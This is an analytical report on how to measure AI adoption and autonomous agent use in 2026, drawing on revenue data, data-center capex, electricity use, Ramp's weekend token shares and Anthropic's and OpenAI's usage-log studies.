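Costa argues that the four series disagree partly because they measure different things, and that the remaining gaps favor each publisher's investments. The recommendation to report the whole range and name the likely bias is sensible, but the evidence for bias is weaker than it looks.

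The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and put it well ahead, but the independent panel did too. Menlo's result is compatible with both. If 80 companies each pay OpenAI $10,000 for chat subscriptions and 45 companies each pay Anthropic $30,000 for coding agents, OpenAI has far more customers but far less revenue. Only two of the publishers invest in these companies, so chance could also easily explain why each one's result favors the company it backs.

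Revenue figures offer a rough check on Menlo's estimate. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic's total revenue was $1.382 billion and OpenAI's was about $3.4 billion. If businesses provided 30% to 40% of OpenAI's revenue, they paid it between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, about the same as Anthropic's total. Menlo's market shares imply that Anthropic led OpenAI by almost 50%. The discrepancy fits Costa's suspicion, but Menlo counts spending on AI applications separately from spending on models and may have counted workplace ChatGPT subscriptions as applications. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was clearly ahead in business revenue.

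The publishers' interests may have influenced what they chose to measure more than what they found. Investors in Anthropic have good reason to measure spending, and investors in OpenAI to count users. Both surveys could be accurate and still mislead someone who read only one. Ramp has no reported stake in either company, yet its change of method in June moved Anthropic's April figure by about twice the gap between the two companies.

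### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic filed its public prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026) but has put off any listing until 2027.

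Outsiders have better reason to trust revenue figures in a prospectus, because investors can sue the company over a material misstatement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Auditors also check the annual accounts, though they usually do only a lighter review of the quarterly ones. The SEC doesn't vouch for the figures, as the cover of Anthropic's prospectus states.

A publicly listed company must also show the standard financial measures beside any it prefers to use. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million under GAAP and a profit of $2.463 billion on a measure it defined itself.

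Leaked figures are sometimes accurate. In August, Bloomberg's Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported on documents that Anthropic had shown to investors, which put its second-quarter revenue at about $11.5 billion, and the later filing matched. But outsiders could not have known in advance that this leak was accurate and that the $70 billion figure for OpenAI was not. Now that Anthropic is listed, a regulator can expect its revenue figures within about six weeks of the end of each quarter.

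Companies don't have to publish how many tokens their models process or how much of their revenue comes from agents, even if their accounts are audited or their shares are publicly listed. US accounting rules require companies to break revenue down into categories, but managers have a lot of freedom to choose them. Separating usage fees from subscriptions would help most, and Anthropic already does this to calculate its run-rate. But if Northgate and Pell both paid by the token, their bills would still fall into the same category.

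## Cloud companies' spending on data centers

AI companies' revenue reflects what customers have already paid for, whereas capital expenditure (capex) on data centers comes before the new machines have done any work. The four biggest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta. The first three rent computing capacity to other firms through their cloud businesses, while Meta builds mostly for its own products. All four report their capex to investors every quarter, along with what they expect to spend over the year.

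### The plans for 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the four companies' forecasts from their earnings calls:

| Company | 2026 forecast, as of January | 2026 forecast, as of October | Spent in July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
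| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), so the October forecasts imply growth of 76% to 80%. All four say they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

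The total depends on what counts as capex. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's forecast covers robots and satellites as well as data centers. Amazon's third-quarter total was $78.7 billion with finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat like purchases), but 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion. Its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65% of the larger figure. The definition matters more for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a FactSet estimate of nearly $800 billion for 2026, which includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. A legal threshold of $750 billion would fall between that total and the total without them.

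Some of the increase comes from higher prices for parts. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its budget to rising memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon gave the same reason for raising its forecast by $20 billion in July, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. If both companies are right, about $45 billion of the roughly $320 billion increase over 2025, or one-seventh, covers higher prices rather than extra machines.

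Capex can also fall while demand rises. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October, but only because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity that it had agreed to rent. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). The cut therefore did not reflect a slowdown in AI use.

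### From a dollar to a working chip

A cloud company has to find land, put up a building and connect it to the power grid before its chips can produce tokens. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, whose parts last between seven and forty years. According to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), Microsoft similarly spent about three-quarters of its total on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and its total spending included higher memory and storage costs.

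New servers can start work soon after they reach a finished building, but a new site takes years to build. Meta owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. It will start paying rent on one in 2028 and on the other in 2029. The other owners' 80%, about $33 billion, isn't in Meta's capital budget, although Meta will use the buildings. EMARKETER puts Meta's future data center leases at $279 billion, up from $183 billion a quarter earlier.

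Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that pace, it would install roughly 2.25 million a year. Companies report physical numbers like this less often than spending. The chip count is a better starting point for estimating capacity than the $220 billion spending figure, because it leaves out warehouses and doesn't change with the price of memory. A breakdown by chip type would make it more useful.

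None of the four companies routinely reports how it divides its chips between training models and serving customers, or how many chips are idle. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing to serve users is one guide, and Anthropic's prospectus is another. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. The research figure is doubtful because *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives a lower figure for all compute and infrastructure costs, 55% of revenue or about $9 billion. Serving customers therefore took about 20% of the total by Kahn's numbers and about 27% by Zinner's.

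An analyst estimating autonomous work can't simply exclude spending on chips that serve no customers, because an AI company whose agents run experiments overnight would probably record the cost of the agents' chips as research.

Renting makes it harder to tell which company's capex pays for which AI work. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its own capex is therefore almost useless for estimating how much work its models do. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google has begun to sell complete systems built around its AI chips, called TPUs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, treats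 systems it plans to sell as inventory, so they don't appear in its capex.

The remaining shares are undisclosed, so the ones used here are invented. Suppose 80% of the $65 of servers run AI, half of those serve customers, and the serving machines are in use 60% of the time. Then $52 buys AI servers, $26 buys AI servers for customers, and just under $16 pays for machines that are serving customers at any given moment. If the company raised the training share from half to 70%, the $16 would fall to about $9 with no change in capex. Even the owner of the chips may not know how much of that remainder goes to work like Pell Freight's overnight invoices and how much goes to work like Northgate Software's supervised coding.

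### Why doubled spending doesn't double capacity

Capex is a flow, the amount a company spends in a year, but the limit on how much work AI can do is a stock, the machines that are running. Suppose a cloud company has spent $100 million a year for many years. Its machines start running the year after it pays for them and last five years. In year 3 it doubles its spending.

| Year | Spending | Machines starting work | Machines retired | Working capacity |
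|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

In year 3 spending has doubled, but working capacity hasn't changed. A year later capacity is up 20%, and it doubles only in year 8, when the company has replaced all of its old machines at the new rate. The lag also applies when spending falls. If the company halved its spending to 100 in year 4, its capacity would still grow by 20% that year.

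Actual spending has grown much faster than this. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so spending grew by about 64% in 2025 and by nearly 80% in 2026. If machines start work a year after the companies buy them, those that started in 2026 were bought with the $410 billion spent in 2025. Most of the effect of the 2026 spending should come in 2027 or later.

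Counting capacity in dollars also leaves out improvements in chips. A dollar of 2026 servers can usually produce more tokens than a dollar of 2022 servers, so capacity measured in tokens grows faster than the dollar figures in the table. Higher memory prices have the opposite effect.

### Spending on demand that may not arrive

Because of the delay, a company has to decide what to build before it knows how much customers will want. Jassy expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Amazon is building for that growth now. So capex reflects both the demand executives expect and their fear of having too little capacity if competitors have enough. Because these executives are well informed and are spending their companies' money, their expectations are better evidence than remarks on an earnings call, though they can still be wrong.

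The best-known case is the fiber-optic network that US telecom companies built in the late 1990s. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. K. G. Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was only about doubling each year. In September 2002, The Wall Street Journal reported an estimate that less than 3% of the installed fiber was in use. By then several of the companies that laid it were bankrupt.

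That percentage somewhat overstates the mistake. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so it made sense to lay far more strands than anyone needed at the time. Engineers also found ways to send much more data through each strand, which left more of the others unused.

AI data centers could end up with excess capacity, as fiber networks did. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If it succeeds, the same machines could do ten times as much work, and Meta would need ten times as much use to keep them busy. Fiber laid in 1999 was still useful a decade later, but a server that sits idle for three years has lost half of its six-year accounting life. Owners of AI servers therefore have a stronger reason to cut prices and fill them. An overbuild might cause a surge in autonomous work, because running agents through the night would cost very little.

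### Evidence that customers are waiting

Cloud companies answer the comparison with fiber by saying they can't build fast enough. Hood's remark about demand is typical. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Jassy had earlier told investors that customers had booked AWS capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. S&P Global (2026) also found that demand exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, though its analysts couldn't yet connect the spending to clear returns.

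A shortage is good evidence that the existing machines are busy, but weaker evidence that they are working for end users. Some of the demand comes from AI companies that want chips to train models, and S&P Global's account includes the cloud companies' own use. Executives who are spending this much also have a reason to emphasize shortages.

Contracts are harder to exaggerate. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results list $677 billion of business that commercial customers have signed for but Microsoft hasn't yet delivered, up 73% in a year. This backlog includes ordinary software as well as AI. AWS's backlog more than doubled in a year, to $578 billion.

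A large part of these backlogs comes from AI companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus commits it to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years. The Amazon commitment equals about 19% of the AWS backlog. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it can cancel any Microsoft capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

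Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that customers can reduce or end with little or no notice. At the end of June, its customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future business, roughly $1 for every $26 that Anthropic has promised the three cloud companies. If those customers left, Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies the money while the chips sat unused. A backlog therefore shows who would bear the loss if cloud companies built too much, but not whether anyone will need the capacity. Its value also depends on AI companies being able to pay.

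The rent for an AI chip should be a better test, because an owner with idle chips would lower the price to find a renter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on short-term computing, which it buys at a higher price when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. That is about half of its $9.86 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter. This suggests that chips are scarce, because companies don't usually pay extra for something they could easily get elsewhere.

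Still, Anthropic is one buyer with unusually fast growth, and its costs aren't a market price. A fall in even a good index of chip rents would be ambiguous, because the rent for an old chip drops whenever a better one comes out. To separate falling demand from aging, an analyst would have to compare rents across several generations of chips. If rents for the newest chips fell too, while their supply barely grew, that would be a warning sign of idle capacity.

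The most direct evidence of use is a token count. Amazon (2026) reported that the number of tokens processed by Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models, grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while AWS capex roughly doubled. The two growth rates needn't match, because the machines that processed those tokens were bought with earlier spending, but an estimate of token growth based on capex growth would have been about eight times too low. Some of Bedrock's growth may also be existing use that moved from other services, because Amazon added OpenAI's models to Bedrock during 2026.

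### Electricity as a physical check

Chips need electricity to work, so those not yet installed use none. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that tracks energy use, estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026). In November the IEA projected that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

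If data centers' electricity use rises from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years, it grows about 16% a year, far more slowly than capex. This is partly because electricity use depends on the whole stock of machines, including those that run ordinary websites and company databases, while capex covers only one year's purchases. Newer chips also do more work per unit of electricity. The IEA expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment to hold back growth, so some of the money will buy machines that have to wait for power.

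Unlike spending, electricity use shows whether capacity is running. It also doesn't change when memory prices rise, when a company switches from buying to leasing, or when Anthropic's machines are recorded in Amazon's accounts. If data centers went largely unused, as the fiber networks did, their electricity use would be far below what the installed chips could draw, because an idle server draws much less power than a busy one.

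The IEA's global total is too rough for this test. It is a model estimate based partly on server shipments and assumptions about how heavily the servers are used, so it isn't independent of the purchases it would be used to check. Meter readings from individual sites would be much better. A site with a 100-megawatt connection can use at most about 73,000 megawatt-hours in a month, so a reading of 51,000 would mean it ran at about 70% of its limit. A regulator could get such readings from utilities within weeks, and a cloud company would find them hard to manipulate.

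Even an exact measurement of a data center's electricity use wouldn't show how many tokens it produced. If the site replaced its chips with ones that produced three times as many tokens per kilowatt-hour, its output could triple while its electricity use stayed the same. The measurement also wouldn't show what the tokens were for, because a data center training a model draws power day and night, and so does one running unsupervised agents.

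## The weekend test for autonomous agents

Software can run on weekends, when most office workers are off. If agents did a large share of AI's work without people, a good deal of it should happen on Sundays. Kharazian and Stevens tested this with daily counts of the tokens that Ramp's customers use, and published the result on November 30, 2026.

### Sunday's share of token use

Kharazian and Stevens test a common assumption among investors, that agents working around the clock account for a growing share of AI use. If that were true, they argue, businesses would spread their token use more evenly over the week than their other activity, and the share of tokens used on weekends would be rising. An agent running constantly would use one-seventh of its tokens, or 14.3%, on Sundays.

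Token use held steady from Monday to Friday and dropped sharply at the weekend. Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of corporate card transactions (6.5%). Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. They add that agents have not produced the "software factories" that many people in the technology industry describe, in which agents write and ship code with little human review.

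The figures support the claim about starting jobs better than the claim about supervising them. An engineer who gives an agent a job on a Tuesday may watch every step or leave it to run alone, and the tokens are used on Tuesday either way.

### A mixture model

Suppose business token use has two parts. Agents that run around the clock account for a share *a* of all tokens, and one-seventh of their tokens fall on a Sunday. The rest is human-paced, and a share *h* of it falls on a Sunday. Then

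Sunday share = a × 1/7 + (1 − a) × h

and solving for the round-the-clock share gives

a = (Sunday share − h) / (1/7 − h)

If human-paced AI use follows card transactions, *h* is 6.5%. For late 2025, *a* is then (9.8 − 6.5) / (14.3 − 6.5), or about 42%. For the third quarter of 2026 it is slightly below zero, which is impossible. Other values of *h* give very different answers:

| Sunday share of human-paced use (h) | Round-the-clock share, late 2025 | Round-the-clock share, third quarter of 2026 |
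|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 44% |
| 3% | 60% | 29% |
| 5% | 52% | 14% |
| 6.5% | 42% | −3% |

Nobody has measured *h*. The 6.5% for card transactions is a poor substitute, because employees also use cards for Sunday flights and hotels, and some charges are automatic renewals that can fall on any day. If a fifth of card transactions were renewals spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share of the rest would be about 4.6%.

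The late-2025 figure is also a problem for the comparison with cards. If *h* had been 6.5% in late 2025, agents running around the clock would have used 42% of business tokens at the time, and almost all of them would since have stopped. Kharazian and Stevens presumably don't believe that. The more natural explanation is that people themselves used AI unusually heavily on Sundays in 2025. But in that case *h* differs from the card figure and changes over time, so the match with cards in 2026 could be a coincidence.

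Whatever the value of *h*, round-the-clock agents could have accounted for at most 44% of tokens in the third quarter (6.3 / 14.3), which would be their share if people used no AI on Sundays.

### Why Sunday's share might have fallen

The round-the-clock share must have fallen if *h* stayed the same, but it could have stayed level or risen if *h* fell. A constant share of 15% fits both quarters if *h* dropped from 9.0% to 4.9%, and a rise in the share from 5% to 20% fits if *h* dropped from 9.6% to 4.3%.

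A decline in the share of use that comes from hobby projects could have caused such a drop. In late 2025, enthusiasts who built things at the weekend on a company account may have made up a larger share of heavy users. As employers made coding agents a standard tool, a larger share of tokens would have come from people who use them only at work.

Some early users also worked weekends. Kharazian (2025) found signs in restaurant and delivery receipts that a sixth workday was becoming more common in San Francisco, and not only at technology firms. The extra day is more likely to be a Saturday than a Sunday, but the finding shows that even the working week of Ramp's customers can change within about a year.

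The mix of firms in the data may have changed too. Ramp takes its token counts from Token Spend Management, which it launched in July 2026, so the late-2025 figure probably comes from early testers or from records that customers imported later. Suppose startups use 11% of their tokens on Sundays and established companies use 5%. If startups' share of all tokens fell from 80% in late 2025 to 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the overall Sunday share would fall from 9.8% to 6.3% without any firm changing its habits.

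Holidays explain less of the fall. Thanksgiving and Christmas reduce weekday use in the last quarter, which raises Sunday's share of the week. Even if every day of Christmas week were as quiet as a Sunday, that week would raise the 13-week average of Sunday's share by only about 0.6 points, compared with a fall of 3.5 points.

Token budgets may have reduced weekend use in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that companies now commonly set them, at anywhere from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. An employee near the limit would probably cut long unattended runs before cutting help with the day's work. The trend of using as many tokens as possible started only in 2026, so it can't explain the high weekend share in late 2025.

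Sunday's share of tokens can also fall while total Sunday work rises. Sunday tokens rose if all tokens grew by more than 56% between the two quarters, which they almost certainly did, since Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens about 20-fold in the year to July. In the row of the table where *h* is 3%, the round-the-clock share falls by about half, so if total tokens grew fivefold, round-the-clock agents would still have used about 2.4 times as many tokens as before. Kharazian and Stevens's claim is about shares, which matters to investors, but a regulator worried about unsupervised agents would care at least as much about the total.

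### Unsupervised work on weekdays

The mixture model, like Kharazian and Stevens' argument, assumes that autonomous agents work at the same rate every day, but many have no reason to. In a December 2 comment on the Substack version of Stevens' note, a reader posting as Foundation's Edge replied that work arrives on weekdays. An agent that closed every customer service ticket without human help would still use most of its tokens from Monday to Friday, because that is when customers write in.

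Adding this kind of agent to the model shows how much it matters. Let *b* be the share of tokens used by unsupervised agents that respond to incoming work, and *d* the share of that work that arrives on Sundays:

Sunday share = a × 1/7 + b × d + (1 − a − b) × h

Suppose *h* is 6.5% and *d* is 4%. If 10% of tokens come from round-the-clock agents and 39% from agents that respond to incoming work, Sunday's share is 6.3%, the figure Ramp found. If people direct all AI use, Sunday's share is 6.5%. Sunday's share would therefore be almost the same whether about half of all tokens were unsupervised or none were.

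Customer service alone can't account for 39% of tokens. Even in October, its share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify was far smaller than that, and engineering's was far larger. So the objection matters only if coding agents also respond to incoming work.

Some autonomous agents start work in response to something a person does. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes a pipeline that starts when a customer files a support ticket and produces a proposed software fix for an engineer to review. Nobody directs the agent between the ticket and the fix, so most of its work is autonomous.

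Developers are also cutting the tokens that idle agents use. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) summarizes a talk by Clement Pang, who builds an open-source system for running many agents at once. Agents often have to wait for automated tests on new code, and some waited in a loop that kept using tokens. Pang recommends having the agent write a small script that wakes it only when something happens. If most of those events come from engineers changing code on weekdays, an agent that once used tokens all weekend would use almost none on weekends, even though it was supervised no more than before.

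The Sunday figure also misses long jobs that people start during the week. A job started at five on a Friday afternoon has to run for more than 31 hours to use any tokens on Sunday, and one started at the same time on a Tuesday has to run for more than four days. Sunday's share can therefore detect agents that run for days or start on a schedule, but not agents that work alone for six hours. Saturday would be a better test of Friday's overnight jobs.

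Some employees use far more tokens than they could check. SemiAnalysis reports that the heaviest user at Meta used about 280 billion tokens in 30 days, or more than 9 billion a day. If 1% of those were newly generated text, as is typical for agents on OpenRouter, that person's agents wrote about 70 million words a day. Much of this was probably waste, since Meta employees were competing for places on a leaderboard, but nobody was supervising it closely on weekdays or weekends.

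Another reader, posting as State of Play, gave a reason to think Kharazian and Stevens are right about supervision anyway. According to this reader, AT&T has nearly 500 agent workflows in production. All of them started under human oversight, and a workflow gets more autonomy only after its accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. If other companies are as careful, the number of agents could grow quickly while people still approve most of their work.

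But with AT&T's approach, the Sunday test would also miss the shift that matters, from supervised to autonomous work. When the company decides that a workflow no longer needs approval, the same requests keep arriving on the same days and the agent uses about the same number of tokens, so Sunday's share doesn't change.

### Agent use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter measures agent use without relying on the calendar. Each month, it labels every API key (the code that identifies a customer's account or program) as human, agentic or mixed, based on how often the key's requests call tools, how many turns each conversation has, and how quickly one request follows another. Agentic keys first used more tokens than human ones on February 6, and by the last week of September they used about seven times as many. They accounted for 76% of all tokens in October, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes'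 *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

Agents' share on OpenRouter rose almost tenfold over roughly the period when Sunday's share on Ramp fell by a third. The two services have different customers, so each trend could be accurate for its own customers, but both could also hold for the same firms. A coding agent at Northgate Software, the invented firm where engineers approve every step, would call tools constantly and send requests in quick succession, so OpenRouter would probably label its key agentic. It would also stop on Friday evening when the engineers do. The two trends together fit Kharazian and Stevens' conclusion, but they fit equally well with agents that respond to weekday requests without supervision.

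### Data that would settle it

The easiest improvement would be to measure *h*. OpenRouter could publish Sunday's share separately for human and agentic keys, and the human figure would be a much better estimate of *h* than card transactions. If agentic keys had the same weekly pattern as human ones, round-the-clock agents would have to be rare on the platform. Ramp could compare cached tokens, which it already uses as a proxy for agentic use, with all other tokens in the same way. It could also recalculate the Sunday share for firms that appear in both quarters, to remove the effect of changes in the mix of firms.

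Hour-of-day data would show overnight work during the week. Pell Freight, the invented company whose agents process the day's invoices from six in the evening, would, like Northgate, have a Sunday share near zero if no invoices arrived that day. Hourly data would distinguish the two because Pell would use most of its tokens while its staff slept. Analysts would have to allow for employees in other time zones, since an engineer working normal hours in Bangalore would seem to be working overnight in California.

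A breakdown by department would show whether the weekday pattern comes from engineers or from customer queues. Ramp probably has the data, since its customers can sort their AI spending by user or API key and organize it by team or project (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*). If token use in customer service closely followed ticket arrivals, including in the evenings and on Sundays, staff probably weren't approving the replies.

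Timing data, however detailed, can only suggest who was in charge. Foundation's Edge proposed a more direct test, which records who started each run and who acted on its output in a sample of sessions. This would identify an agent that starts when a ticket arrives and issues the refund itself. It wouldn't distinguish a Northgate engineer from one who leaves an agent alone overnight and uses the result in the morning, because employees start the run and act on the output in both cases. Telling them apart would also require a record of what people approved or interrupted while the agent was working. The companies that make coding agents can log this in their own products.

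## AI providers' own usage records

The company that makes an AI agent can log when a person typed an instruction, whether they approved the next action, and how long the agent worked before it stopped. Ramp's daily token counts can't show whether anyone was watching an agent. Provider records come closer than any other signal to measuring the share of AI use that no one is directing, which analysts otherwise have to guess. Anthropic and OpenAI both published studies of their logs in 2026.

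### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's February study divides use of Claude Code into turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product contributed to it.

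The longest turns peaked in January, though, and became somewhat shorter from the middle of the month, while the number of Claude Code users doubled. Anthropic suspects that turns got shorter because the newcomers changed the mix of users, and because people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

Turn length is also a rough proxy for autonomy. A faster model does the same job in a shorter turn. If an agent splits a 40-minute job among four helpers working in parallel, the turn might shrink to ten minutes even though nobody supervised the agent more closely.

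Approvals are a more direct measure. By default, Claude Code asks the user before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of how closely they watch. Most of their sessions probably contain no interruption. A typical session has about four turns, so if each turn had the same 9% chance of interruption, about 31% of experienced users' sessions would include one (1 − 0.91⁴ ≈ 0.31).

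Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had roughly four prompts, each of which set off about ten actions.

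In an automatically approved session, the AI takes many steps that nobody directs or approves, but a person still decides most of what the work should be.

### Scoring single actions on the API

Anthropic knows much less about agents that customers build on its API. Each request arrives separately, with whatever instructions and history the customer's software sends, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link requests from the same job. Pell Freight, the invented company whose agents process invoices overnight, might send thousands of requests in an evening, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether one agent had worked for six hours or 360 agents had worked for a minute each.

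The February study therefore treats actions one at a time. The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, in which a model uses a tool to do something such as edit a file or send a message. Claude read each call with its context and rated its autonomy from 1 to 10. A low score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score that it was operating independently. The researchers set no fixed criteria for each level and relied on Claude's judgment. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores:

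| Group of tool calls | Average autonomy |
|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 |
| Routine checks on whether systems are working | 8.0 |

The scores can rank kinds of work, but a score of 8 doesn't mean the agent does 80% of the work alone. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

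Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. When the researchers checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, a call might include a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. At least 27% of calls therefore had no apparent human involvement. A person may still have been involved in some of those, because a customer's software can ask a clerk for approval without Anthropic knowing.

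The 27% is probably the best available figure for the undirected share, but it is a share of calls, not tokens. If calls with a person involved used twice as many tokens as undirected calls, the undirected share of tokens would be about 16% (27 / (27 + 2 × 73)). The figure also dates from last winter, and jobs with many calls, such as coding, count for more in it than short ones.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the share of calls with no person involved would probably rise if customers gave agents bigger jobs, even if attitudes to supervision stayed the same.

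### From chat to agents at OpenAI

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's logs to study Codex, its coding and office-work agent. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. The researchers compared people on personal plans, people on workplace plans and OpenAI's own staff:

| June 2026 | Personal plans | Workplace plans | OpenAI staff |
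|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

On workplace plans, the 17.3% of active users who used Codex produced 63.3% of all tokens with it. The average Codex user generated about ten times as many tokens with the agent as the average active user did with ChatGPT ((63.3 / 17.3) / (36.7 / 100) ≈ 10). A survey that asked workers only whether they use agents would miss most of that difference.

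Many Codex turns were conversation rather than delegated work, since only 60.3% used any tool. The share for ChatGPT turns was 21.9%.

Task size is better evidence of delegation. Johnston and colleagues had a model read requests from a small sample of personal accounts and estimate how long each would take an experienced person. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request estimated to take more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

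The mix of requests must have shifted toward large tasks. Sending more requests of the same kind would also raise both shares, because each request is another chance to cross the threshold, but it can't explain the whole rise. If every user sent the same number of requests and the mix stayed constant, the one-hour figures would require 2.8 times as many requests per user, while the eight-hour figures would require 14 times as many. The model judged what users asked for, not whether Codex delivered it.

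The evidence also comes only from personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The findings may not hold for companies, which account for much more of the agent use.

### Growth inside firms that already use AI

Chatterji and colleagues found that about half of the sevenfold growth in ChatGPT Enterprise text came from firms that had already adopted the product, so a yes-or-no adoption rate would not have reflected that half.

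Usage growth sped up in early 2026 among all customers at once, regardless of when they had joined. If the cause were firms learning to use the product over time, growth should have sped up at different dates for customers who joined at different times. A common cause, perhaps better models, is more likely.

A yes-or-no adoption rate would also miss a change from chat to agents. At OpenAI, the legal and recruiting teams got almost none of their AI output from Codex in January 2026. The share rose to about 20% by early April and to about 75% within a month. A firm that made the same change would have reported using AI to the Census Bureau in both January and May, and Ramp would have counted it as paying for AI both times.

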